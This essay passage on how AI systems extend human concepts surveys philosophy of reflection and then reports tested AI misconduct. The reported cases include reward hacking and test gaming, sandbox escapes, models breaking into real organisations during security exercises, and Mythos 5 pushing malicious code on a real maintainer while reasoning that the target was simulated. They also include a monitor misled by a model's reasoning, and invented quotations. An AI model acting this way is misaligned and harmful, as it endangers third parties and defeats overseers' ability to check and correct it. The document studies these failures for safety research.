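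Carlsmith argues that a refusal applies to an action, while a long-term goal applies to the future as a whole. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action imaginable. Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats in photographs, which a system can do reliably without having the human concept of a cat. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a concept much closer to the human one. An AI might likewise have a concept, "schmonesty", that differs from honesty in some strange cases, and still refuse to lie in every case that matters.

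The care-plan example supports him up to a point. Suppose the hospital uses the model only to reject plans that score 5 or less, then picks one of the rest at random. About 2% of the approved plans are sedation plans, so patients are far safer than under a planner that considers 500 plans and picks the one with the highest score. Now suppose the hospital picks the cheapest approved plan. Sedated patients need fewer nurses, so the cheapest approved plan may well be a sedation plan. Choosing plans for their low cost can therefore select for the same error, even though nothing is maximising the concept of patient welfare any more.

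Carlsmith recognises this problem, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. An AI that is forbidden to lie could look for a way to take power without technically lying. He also worries that its aversion to lying may be too weak, or may stop applying properly when its model of the world changes, as in model splintering. He agrees that developers will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, so some of the pressure will remain. He mainly hopes that people can use AIs of intermediate ability to find a safer way to build superintelligence, while still restricting those AIs' opportunities to do serious harm. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence with alien drives.

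Carlsmith seems right that the book moves too quickly from imperfect generalisation to catastrophe. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes the related criticism that the book assumes, with little argument, that nobody can soon build superintelligence without giving it long-term goals. But the comparison with an image classifier favours Carlsmith's case. KataGo, too, only had to recognise which groups of stones were in danger, and it did so very well until an opponent began to search for exceptions. Carlsmith's case is strongest where nothing in the system gains from finding such exceptions. A commercial agent told to make as much money as possible without breaking the law would gain a lot from finding them.

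Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid such a jump by raising an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then training and testing it again at the new level. That would help with new abilities, but the AI's first real opportunity to do serious harm would still come outside the tests.

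### Keeping the interpreter separate

The proposal from the 2023 exchange was to have one system pursue a goal while another interprets it. The objection was that the first system would try to fool the second.

Training with a reward model already uses this arrangement, and shows that the objection is sound. The reward models in Wang, Du and colleagues' experiments had no stake in the chatbots' success, yet the chatbots still learned to exploit them. They didn't have to plan a deception, because training reinforced whatever happened to score well. Separation removes the interpreter's incentive to distort the goal but does not correct its mistakes.

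Making the two systems less alike may not help much either. Wang, Du and colleagues found that reward models slightly favoured chatbots built from the same family of models, by about 0.1 standard deviations. But training didn't exploit same-family reward models any more than those from another family.

Updating the interpreter during training works better than leaving it fixed. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write stories and another to plan alignment research, with a stronger language model standing in for a human expert. When they trained against an unchanging judge, the expert's ratings began to fall within a few hundred steps. At best, this training achieved 8% of the possible improvement in stories and 39% in research plans. When they repeatedly fine-tuned the judge on the expert's written comments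 about the latest outputs, they achieved the full improvement in both tasks. This took a third as many expert reviews for stories, and a tenth as many for research plans, as training directly on the expert's scores. Rewriting the judge's instructions instead achieved at most about 35% of the improvement. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

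Random checks also help. Wang, Du and colleagues sometimes replaced the reward model's score with the gold score and penalised the chatbot if the reward model's score was much higher. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones when the expected penalty was the same. When they instead checked only replies that a fixed rule flagged as suspicious, slightly more replies than expected fell just below the rule's threshold, which is weak evidence that the chatbot had begun to learn to avoid the checks.

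All these remedies need a judge who is more reliable than the interpreter. Ye and Benton had one, since their expert was a stronger model than the ones it supervised. If a system were more capable than anyone available to check it, the experts' own concept of flourishing would come under the same optimisation pressure, and the system could search for plans that they would mistakenly approve.

Developers can keep one interpreter out of training and use it only to check the finished system, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. The system then can't adapt to that interpreter's mistakes during training. But if the developers respond to each alarm by retraining until it stops, they are selecting for systems whose faults the interpreter misses.

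## How people extend their own concepts

Anyone could have told the CoinRun agent which goal was right, but nobody has a ready answer for how "human" or "flourishing" should extend to new cases. Researchers therefore usually take the correct extension to be whatever people would accept after thinking about it. That standard is useful only if people extend their concepts in a reasonably orderly way and reach similar conclusions, as they sometimes have.

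### One successor, several or none

Armstrong places extensions on a scale that runs from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in our whole theory of what the world contains. On AXRP, he gave energy and mass as examples of concepts with clear successors. Both made sense only within Newton's physics, and broke down when physicists found that light has the same speed however the observer moves. Relativity has a version of each, and Armstrong thought there was no real choice about what those versions should be.

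Mass is a little less tidy than that. In Newton's physics an object's mass is the same for every observer, and it is also the object's momentum divided by its speed. In relativity no single quantity does both jobs. The proper mass *m* is the same for everyone, while momentum divided by speed gives the relativistic mass,

*m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

which grows as the speed *v* approaches the speed of light *c*. For an airliner the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so nobody before relativity had a reason to separate them. At 87% of the speed of light, one is twice the other. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the Newtonians' word "mass" partially referred to both. So even this textbook case of a single successor involves some splintering. It does no harm because the formula converts one quantity into the other,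 and physicists who choose differently still make the same predictions.

Armstrong traces two concepts of temperature back to the remark that it feels hot today. One is the physicist's quantity, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, and the other is the sensation. A metal railing and a wooden one on the same cold morning have the same temperature, but the metal feels colder. Which concept an AI needs depends on its purpose: storing a vaccine requires the first, and keeping a guest comfortable requires mainly the second. The US Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way when it counted tomatoes as vegetables for tax purposes, on the ground that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words and not the botanical one. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recall the case in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*.

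Armstrong's example of a concept with no clear successor is the ancient Greek element "air", which was supposed to rise. Some predictions the Greeks made with their elements still hold, such as that a rock tossed into a pond will fall. Daniel Filan objected that he still talks about air, and that he and an ancient Greek would mostly agree about what around them was air. Armstrong asked whether the gas on another planet would count. The two men seem to be talking about different parts of the old concept. The everyday use survived, but air's role as a basic element did not, because nothing has that role in the modern theory of matter. A doctor who wanted to balance the elements in a patient's body could not keep that goal after the theory changed, though someone who wanted fresh air in a bedroom could.

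A concept therefore seems to have one natural extension when its old features still go together in the new setting, or when the old concept approximated something simple. It seems to have several when the features separate and people had been using the concept for more than one purpose. Armstrong thinks physics is easy because its old concepts approximated something simple. He doubts that anything simple underlies human values. He describes them as pieces of preference that people hold in different situations and that contradict each other when anyone tries to make them precise.

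### From "all men" to votes for women

Values can still be extended well. Armstrong's favourite example is the 1776 statement that "all men are created equal". The men who wrote it did not intend women to vote, but he sees the suffragettes' cause as a fairly direct extension of it. This is probably because the usual grounds for equality among men, such as having interests to protect and being able to reason about them, also apply to women, so people who accepted those grounds found the conclusion hard to reject.

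These changes may look more continuous now than they did at the time. Armstrong has himself argued that people like to think they kept their true values through them, but to some extent decided afterwards which values were the true ones. Contraception, for example, let people enjoy sex without having children. Most people today see this as a fair continuation of what people wanted before, but Armstrong expects that a survey taken before contraception would have produced very mixed answers.

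He makes a similar point about equality before the law. People have strong feelings about fairness, but those feelings depend on the situation, and a storyteller can make almost any behaviour look fair. Legal equality is one principle distilled from those feelings. If people forgot their laws and started again from the feelings alone, they might build something quite different. So more than one extension of a concept can be successful.

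### Embryos and Neanderthals

Armstrong says human rights have been fairly easy to extend because in practice there is a clear division between humans and everything else. People fight hardest over cases where the division is unclear, such as embryos and fetuses. He also imagines that Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with a different kind of intelligence, and might not value some of the things we value.

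An embryo has human parents and human genes, but no thoughts or plans. A surviving Neanderthal would not be *Homo sapiens*, but would have thoughts and plans, and probably customs too, since archaeologists have attributed pierced seashells and pigments to Neanderthals. If "human" means membership of our species, it includes the embryo and excludes the Neanderthal, but if it means having a certain kind of mind, it does the reverse. Healthy adults today fit both definitions, so an AI might never learn which one matters from studying how people treat them.

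Armstrong suggests that people could draw the boundary generously, or could decide not to create or allow cases that would undermine it. A generous boundary seems right for Neanderthals, but it is not a compromise on embryos, because one side wants to include them and the other does not. Avoiding hard cases is a sensible policy for a parliament deciding whether to allow people to engineer very intelligent chimpanzees. The same policy would be alarming in an AI, because the AI could make its instructions easy to apply by getting rid of anyone who was hard to classify.

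Brun argues in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts* that people can defend rival accounts of a contested concept without talking past each other. That seems true of the dispute over whether embryos are "human", because both sides want to settle what the law should do about the same embryos. An AI could not end this dispute by giving each user their own definition of the word.

### Philosophy as out-of-distribution generalisation

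Carlsmith's 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives the account of reflection that bears most directly on AI. He thinks much of what philosophers do is out-of-distribution generalisation. Our judgements about familiar cases are like training data. A philosopher proposes a principle that fits them, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and then tests it on a strange case. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a justified true belief, but most people would say they don't know the time. The philosopher can revise the principle or, if it is attractive enough, reject the judgement. The aim is a reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements about cases fit together. John Rawls coined the term, but the idea goes back to Nelson Goodman, who also invented "grue".

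Philosophers disagree about which judgements should enter the process. Rawls wanted considered judgements, which people make when they can concentrate and which stay stable over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* also quotes David Lewis's more permissive view that intuitions are simply opinions and any of them may enter. Anyone building an AI to extend human concepts would also have to choose which judgements to include.

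Carlsmith says that such an AI would need both the capability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do that kind. He expects the capability to arrive by default eventually, since a system better than people at everything would be better at this too. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* also treats it as possible that AI will become competent at philosophy by default. Carlsmith worries more about disposition. A superintelligence might know exactly how people would extend a concept but extend it differently when it acts.

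Carlsmith gives two reasons why this could be harder than getting an AI to do other research that is difficult to check. First, ethics never gets feedback from experiments. Researchers can check old forecasts to learn which kinds of forecasting work, but they have no similar test for ethics, where a consensus may just be a shared mistake. Second, there may be no objectively correct answer. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Several extensions of our existing morality may be equally available, and we might still want an AI to extend it our way, even though we can't say what our way is. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

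Carlsmith doesn't make too much of this, because an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. He also argues that the stakes are often lower in less clear cases. If you value life and can't decide whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive, you probably have less reason to care about it. But this doesn't hold for embryos, where uncertainty hasn't made people care less.

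His main exception is manipulation. A superintelligence could predict how a person would respond to every possible phrasing, and people have only a rough idea of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Often it couldn't settle an unclear case by asking them, because there might be no time, the situation might be too complicated to explain, or it might foresee that its choice of explanation would determine whether they said yes or no.

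Carlsmith wants developers to collect examples of people extending a principle while making real decisions, which he thinks would be more useful than most academic papers. He would also let AIs reflect on their own values in a secure setting to see what they conclude. Reflection could be unsafe, because an AI that starts out honest might decide that other considerations outweigh honesty. Many of the finer questions can wait until safe AIs can help with them, but researchers need to address manipulation before then because they will be talking to those AIs throughout.

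### Whether reflection leads people to the same place

People start from more varied concepts than they realise. Marti and colleagues asked each of 1,799 Americans to compare one animal or politician with others. Someone assigned "finch", for instance, was asked whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each participant answered 36 such questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so few were guessing. After allowing for the inconsistent answers, they estimated that samples of up to 100 people contained between 5 and 13 distinct versions of each animal concept, and between 9 and 19 of each politician. Participants also overestimated how much others agreed with them.

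The paper gives the average agreement between two people as 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. These figures can't be simple shares of matching answers, because two people chosen at random must agree on a question with two possible answers about half the time or more. The paper's estimates of how many distinct versions of a concept people hold are safer to use. Those estimates concern finches, not ethics, but older work that Marti and colleagues cite is relevant to any concept. William Labov asked people to tell cups from bowls and found that they disagreed more about atypical ones, so human agreement is likely to be weakest on unusual cases, where an AI would most need it.

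Careful thought may not bring people to agree. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral puzzles to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order. In one well-known pair of puzzles, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the first, a bystander can divert it so that it kills one person instead, and in the second, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as the other groups', and it substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

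A follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested whether reflection would help by making some participants wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of the scenario. The effects of order and wording were no smaller for these participants. The effects also appeared among professors who specialised in ethics and philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies confirmed the order effects.

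These experiments lasted minutes, and people who reflect for years might correct for the order in which they first saw the cases. But the results make Carlsmith's worry about manipulation concrete. An AI that consults people about a hard case has to present related cases in some order, and the order alone can change which principle they give it.

Computer simulations can follow reflection to its end. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates his model with a person who holds three views. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert the trolley, and nobody may push a man in front of it. The person then considers the principle that you must let five die if saving them requires killing one. It fits the first and third views and contradicts the second. The model gives each combination of commitments *C* and theory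 *T* the score

0.55 *A*(*C*, *T*) + 0.35 *S*(*T*) + 0.10 *F*(*C* | *C*₀),

where *A* measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, *S* how much it covers with few principles, and *F* how close the commitments are to the original ones, *C*₀. With these weights the person keeps the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. Other weights could favour another solution. Freivogel chose these because they tended to produce complete equilibria, and not because they describe real people.

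He then ran the model on thousands of randomly generated problems, each with two random starting points. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) both led to the same one. Reflection raised the share of pairs with compatible views from 7% to 31%. When he tried every possible starting point on 30 problems, a typical problem had 870 that reached a full equilibrium, and they led to only about 22 different end points. Reflection had ruled out most combinations of views, but it hadn't settled any individual question for everybody, because in all 30 problems every sentence was accepted at some end points and rejected at others.

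*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) found less convergence. Its simulated people consider 32 cases one at a time, each described by five yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, a person can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, or change either part of the principle. Groups of ten who had little in common at the start ended with close to ten different equilibria. Even when all ten began with the same principle, they diverged more if they had more intuitions, because every conflict was another chance to diverge. They converged well only when they also took the cases in the same order, ranked the features alike and had the same habits for resolving conflicts.

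This model probably exaggerates the problem. Two people in it can agree on 30 of the 32 cases and still count as having different equilibria, and nobody can revisit a case they have decided. People don't talk to each other in either simulation. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree as much as they do partly because their members influence one another. If so, an AI that worked out what each person would conclude alone would find more disagreement than the same people would have after arguing with each other.

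### What success can mean when people disagree

The obvious measure of success, how often an AI's verdict on a new case matches a person's, can hide disagreement between cultures. Suppose 90% of people in one country say that a new practice is acceptable and 90% in another, equally large, say that it isn't. An AI that always answers yes will match 90% of people in the first country, 10% in the second and 50% overall. Even an AI that predicted each country's answer perfectly could still lack a way to choose between them. The 2026 study in which GPT-5.4 predicted Americans' choices between lives has this limit, and it also used fairly familiar goods such as income and longevity. A better test would use cases that are new to everyone, report each culture separately, and compare how much the AI disagrees with people to how much people disagree with one another.

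*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* instead proposes aligning an AI with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. Patients, doctors and lawmakers could agree on what the hospital's scheduling agent should count as consent to an operation, without agreeing on what consent ultimately is. They wouldn't foresee every case, so the agent would still have to extrapolate, but from a narrower concept. A recognised body could rule on doubtful cases, as the court did on tomatoes.

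Another possibility is to accept any answer within a reasonable range, which makes the problem easier when people disagree about amounts. Armstrong points out that most people have no definite number of lives that they think the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but nearly any number they might settle on leaves a world with both art and living people. An AI could also combine several candidates cautiously, as the prudent CoinRun agent did. Accepting a range helps much less when the answers are opposed, as they are over destroying an embryo.

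A range of acceptable readings also lets an optimiser choose the one that best suits its goal. If several readings of "consent" are acceptable and the agent has a waiting list to shorten, it will do best with whichever one lets a sedated patient's signature count. Its choices could all be biased in the same direction even if each is defensible by itself. The hospital could reduce this bias by making the agent commit to a reading before it knows which one is convenient. Without a rule like this, a wide range of acceptable answers may not make the agent's problem any easier.

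Carlsmith adds that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, and he thinks such a mistake is catastrophic only if it sends us permanently down the wrong path. By that standard, an AI could succeed with an imperfect extension of a concept as long as people could still change it. Americans took until 1920 to write votes for women into their constitution, and they could do so because nobody in 1776 had the technology to enforce the original reading permanently.

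## How deployed and tested systems have behaved

People can correct an AI's mistakes about unclear cases only if the AI respects the limits they set and they notice when it doesn't. Everyday use of language models and tests that went wrong now provide substantial evidence about both conditions.

### Garriga-Alonso's case for optimism

In November 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on AI safety at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued in an online post that alignment was basically happening. He meant that models try to do what their developers want, which usually includes what users want. He compared them to the world's smartest twelve-year-old, nice and somewhat naive. He saw no sign that more training against imperfect proxies made models' goals worse. As developers added more reinforcement learning, he argued, models became both more capable and better at following intentions.

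His explanation was that models learn what is good and bad from human text, and that a little further training then leads them to favor the good, the reverse of what happens in emergent misalignment.

Garriga-Alonso's main example is an apparent failure. In a test by Apollo Research, a model traded shares for a company. One colleague told it about an unannounced merger while warning about insider trading, another wrote that everyone was counting on it, and the model bought shares based on the tip. Garriga-Alonso thought it had taken the messages as a hint to break the law in a way its managers could deny. The rate of misaligned behaviour was nearly 0% when instructions strongly discouraged such conduct and nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. If he is right, the model had the relevant concepts but misjudged what a vague instruction covered.

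He also cited Cundy and Gleave's success in training a model against a lie detector, although the same method made the model lie far more when the detector was less accurate.

Garriga-Alonso considered the objection that current models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answered that they are also too weak to hide their thoughts. Before acting, they write out their reasoning in a chain of thought that developers can read, and he knew of no case in which it contained a plan to take over the world. He expected developers to use each aligned model to help supervise the next. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) later found no confirmed cases of four leading models sabotaging research, which is consistent with his view.

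### Invented quotations and impossible tasks

Many of the replies were about everyday dishonesty. One critic often asked models for quotations to support their claims, and often got invented ones. In a conversation he shared, ChatGPT made up passages from a scanned document, then made up more when he insisted on real quotations. When Garriga-Alonso tried the same document, the free version of ChatGPT said it couldn't read the file. The paid version gave a short genuine quotation without having read it, and mentioned the problem only when he asked for a longer one.

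The two sides disagreed about whether this was lying. One commenter argued that a model that invents the output of a weather service will invent something that looks like a weather report. An invented quotation will likewise look like what the user wanted, even if nothing in the model intends to deceive. The critic replied that the inventions tend to please the user, and that the model very probably had the information that it couldn't read the file. Another commenter compared the models to a small child who has no concept of truth yet but says "no" when asked about a missing cookie, because that postpones trouble.

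The comparison with the child seems apt, and it affects what to expect from better models. Honest confusion should become rarer as models improve, but a habit of saying whatever avoids trouble could become more effective. In either case, the models can explain what a genuine quotation is, so the failure is in whether they act on that concept.

Reward hacking, in which a system earns the reward for a task without doing the task, is easier to measure. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Garriga-Alonso thought this was rarer than one would expect from reinforcement learning and was declining with each release. A reply cited the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. On impossible coding tasks, the model gamed the tests 35% of the time even when instructed not to write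 code for particular test cases and to say if the task was infeasible. This is evidence against the claim that models follow clearly stated intentions, because the instruction covered this exact situation.

Newer figures partly support him. In 2026 Anthropic gave eight models coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and the much newer Mythos 5.1 in none. The improvement wasn't steady, since Mythos 5, which came between those two models, tried in 59% of runs. This test also differs from the one in the Opus 4.5 system card, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones reported there.

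### Alignment "on easy mode"

Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article that includes an interview with him, accepts much of his case, agreeing that models have learned a good deal about human values from text and that progress has been gradual enough for researchers to learn from their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso emphasizes the second point and argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, because no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over.

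The article's objection is that none of this evidence comes from systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" for that reason. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says basic methods for using AI to oversee stronger AI have worked better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

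A commenter on the original post had explained why AIs might start to behave differently at that point. A chess program doesn't steer towards good endgames until it is strong enough to tell which endgames are good. Likewise, an AI might start to seek power only when it can work out how power would help it achieve its goals. Garriga-Alonso answered that models already know this argument from their training text and still don't act on it. But knowing the argument doesn't make a model able to gain power, and current models would usually fail if they tried.

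### Four break-ins during security tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four occasions when its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All four occurred during exercises in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a target computer. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products.

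In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after replaying the runs many times from chosen points with altered evidence. The replays suggest that the models failed in different ways.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for the name of a user at a fictional company. After a long search, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. When Anthropic paused the run to question the model, 89% of its replies described the company as real, and 75% described the model as having authorisation. It typically assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. In replays, the model continued to engage with the real system about two-thirds of the time, and a record showing that the company was an established business did not change this. A notice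 on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading pages or data. A note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

An unreleased research model was attacking a target machine when the environment shut that machine down. The model searched for it, reached the internet, and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet and attacked neighbouring machines, which it mistook for other competitors' targets. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

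In the case that most worried Anthropic, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model treated the internet as a simulation in almost all of its reasoning. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in the original run.

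The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to give up, but the command for giving up didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and meanwhile strayed into a third party's system.

### The attack on a software maintainer

Mythos 5 also caused the worst incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In July 2026 the institute ran 122 attempts at two security exercises, this time deliberately allowing internet access. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

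In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in its searches. It submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model had first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm, but later wrote that the consequences of its actions were real and continued anyway. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

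The institute's researchers then tested what would have stopped the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary so that the model can keep going. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the situation.

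After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it attacked in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 replays and attacked in the other three. Five other models, of the seven tested, also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would cause real harm.

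### Grounding, extension or motivation

Opus 4.7 comes closest to a plain failure to extend an instruction correctly. Its instructions named a fictional company, and it stretched them to cover a real one with a similar name. It knew that this company was real, and its conduct depended on whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had authorised this, the model conceded every time that nobody had. So it could work out how far its instructions extended, but did so only when asked.

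The research model's behavior looks more like a failure of grounding, since what it called a "simulation" was the real internet. But it also interpreted the evidence with a bias. It took 31% of its findings as signs of a real system, while a separate copy took 66% of the same findings that way. When Anthropic told the model in a further experiment that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay. This suggests that breaking into systems was not its overriding goal.

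A mistaken belief that the internet was a simulation can't fully explain Mythos 5's attack. If it were the only cause, better evidence should have corrected that belief and changed the model's behavior. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, stronger evidence raised the share of replays in which its output stated that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took the next step against the original targets in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence.

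However, a single line stating decisively that the system was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the software by its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This fits a model that has a strong tendency to finish its task, settles doubts in whichever way lets it continue, and gives up when no doubt is left. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise describe "motivated reasoning". All the clearly invalid justifications they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use too.

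This resembles the pressure to shift words' meanings that Armstrong described in 2023. These agents interpreted their own goals, which was the condition his critic had set. Armstrong also asked what a symbol is grounded as, and here the agents' use of the word "simulated" partly tracked whether they could carry on.

In these experiments, information about who might suffer usually changed the models' conduct much less than information about what they were allowed to do. The business record didn't stop Opus 4.7 but the operator's note did, and 16 additions about the maintainer didn't stop Mythos 5 while a direct ban usually did. This partly supports Garriga-Alonso's claim that models follow clear intentions. It is less encouraging for concept extrapolation, which is needed where no instruction applies, as when people leave a stranger's project alone, which they normally do without being told.

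### Other explanations

The test design could explain part of this conduct. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports the institute's warning that its design choices encouraged the behaviour. The exercises called for an attack, and some had no honest solution. In the follow-up experiments, unlike in the original incidents, the models really were in a simulation. A model that recognised this might attack because nobody could get hurt, and still answer questions about harm as if the scenario were real.

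That explanation is hard to apply to Mythos 5. In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model rarely described the results of its actions as fabricated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, so they left it out of the replays. Another difficulty with the explanation is that the original attacks happened on the real internet.

Momentum is a stronger alternative explanation. A language model continues a text, and after hundreds of hostile steps the most natural continuation is another hostile step. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. Momentum would also explain why the model answered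 questions so much better than it acted, because a question interrupts the sequence of steps.

But Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the institute's transcript from one point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays. Momentum should affect every model that receives the same history, so something specific to Mythos 5 must explain the difference.

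The model's training is the obvious candidate for the cause. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason why models differ in how often they try to leave their sandboxes. Its best evidence is a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained to reward hack. That version carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of eight released models ever did. But Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms of it appeared during training but didn't become more common as training went on.

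Another, simpler possible cause of the gap between answers and actions is that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Järviniemi and colleagues mention this possibility but could not test it. If this is the cause, the models learned good answers about harm somewhat as the CoinRun agent learned to move right, in circumstances where answering well usually meant acting well too.

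### Reasoning that misleads the monitor

The Mythos 5 break-in also suggests that readable chains of thought are less reassuring than Garriga-Alonso found them. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have caught the break-in. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation and the attack was therefore permitted. When Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

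Nobody has shown that the model was trying to fool the monitor. It may have written a justification that let it continue, which the monitor then also accepted. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The tools found a signal that the surroundings were real in 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called them simulated. These tools sometimes invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

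Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour, and the filters in its products would have stopped the three main break-ins. The incidents are therefore better evidence of the models' dispositions than of the danger to ordinary customers.

### Better conduct in newer models

Later Anthropic models did better than Mythos 5 in nearly every comparison. The table gives the share of runs with bad conduct in three simulated tests.

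| Model | Tried to leave its sandbox (Anthropic) | Severely harmful action in a security exercise (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% | 0.3% |

The last two columns test similar behaviour, yet Mythos 5.1 scores 33% in one and 0.3% in the other. Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful actions, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model would do elsewhere, but Mythos 5 did much worse on both tests.

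The newer models' improvement may not reflect better alignment, because they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic acknowledges in its own risk report that models could be recognising tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

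In that risk report, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this conclusion in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so the estimate becomes less reliable as capabilities grow. METR did not base the estimate on the safeguards or the alignment training, and it considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

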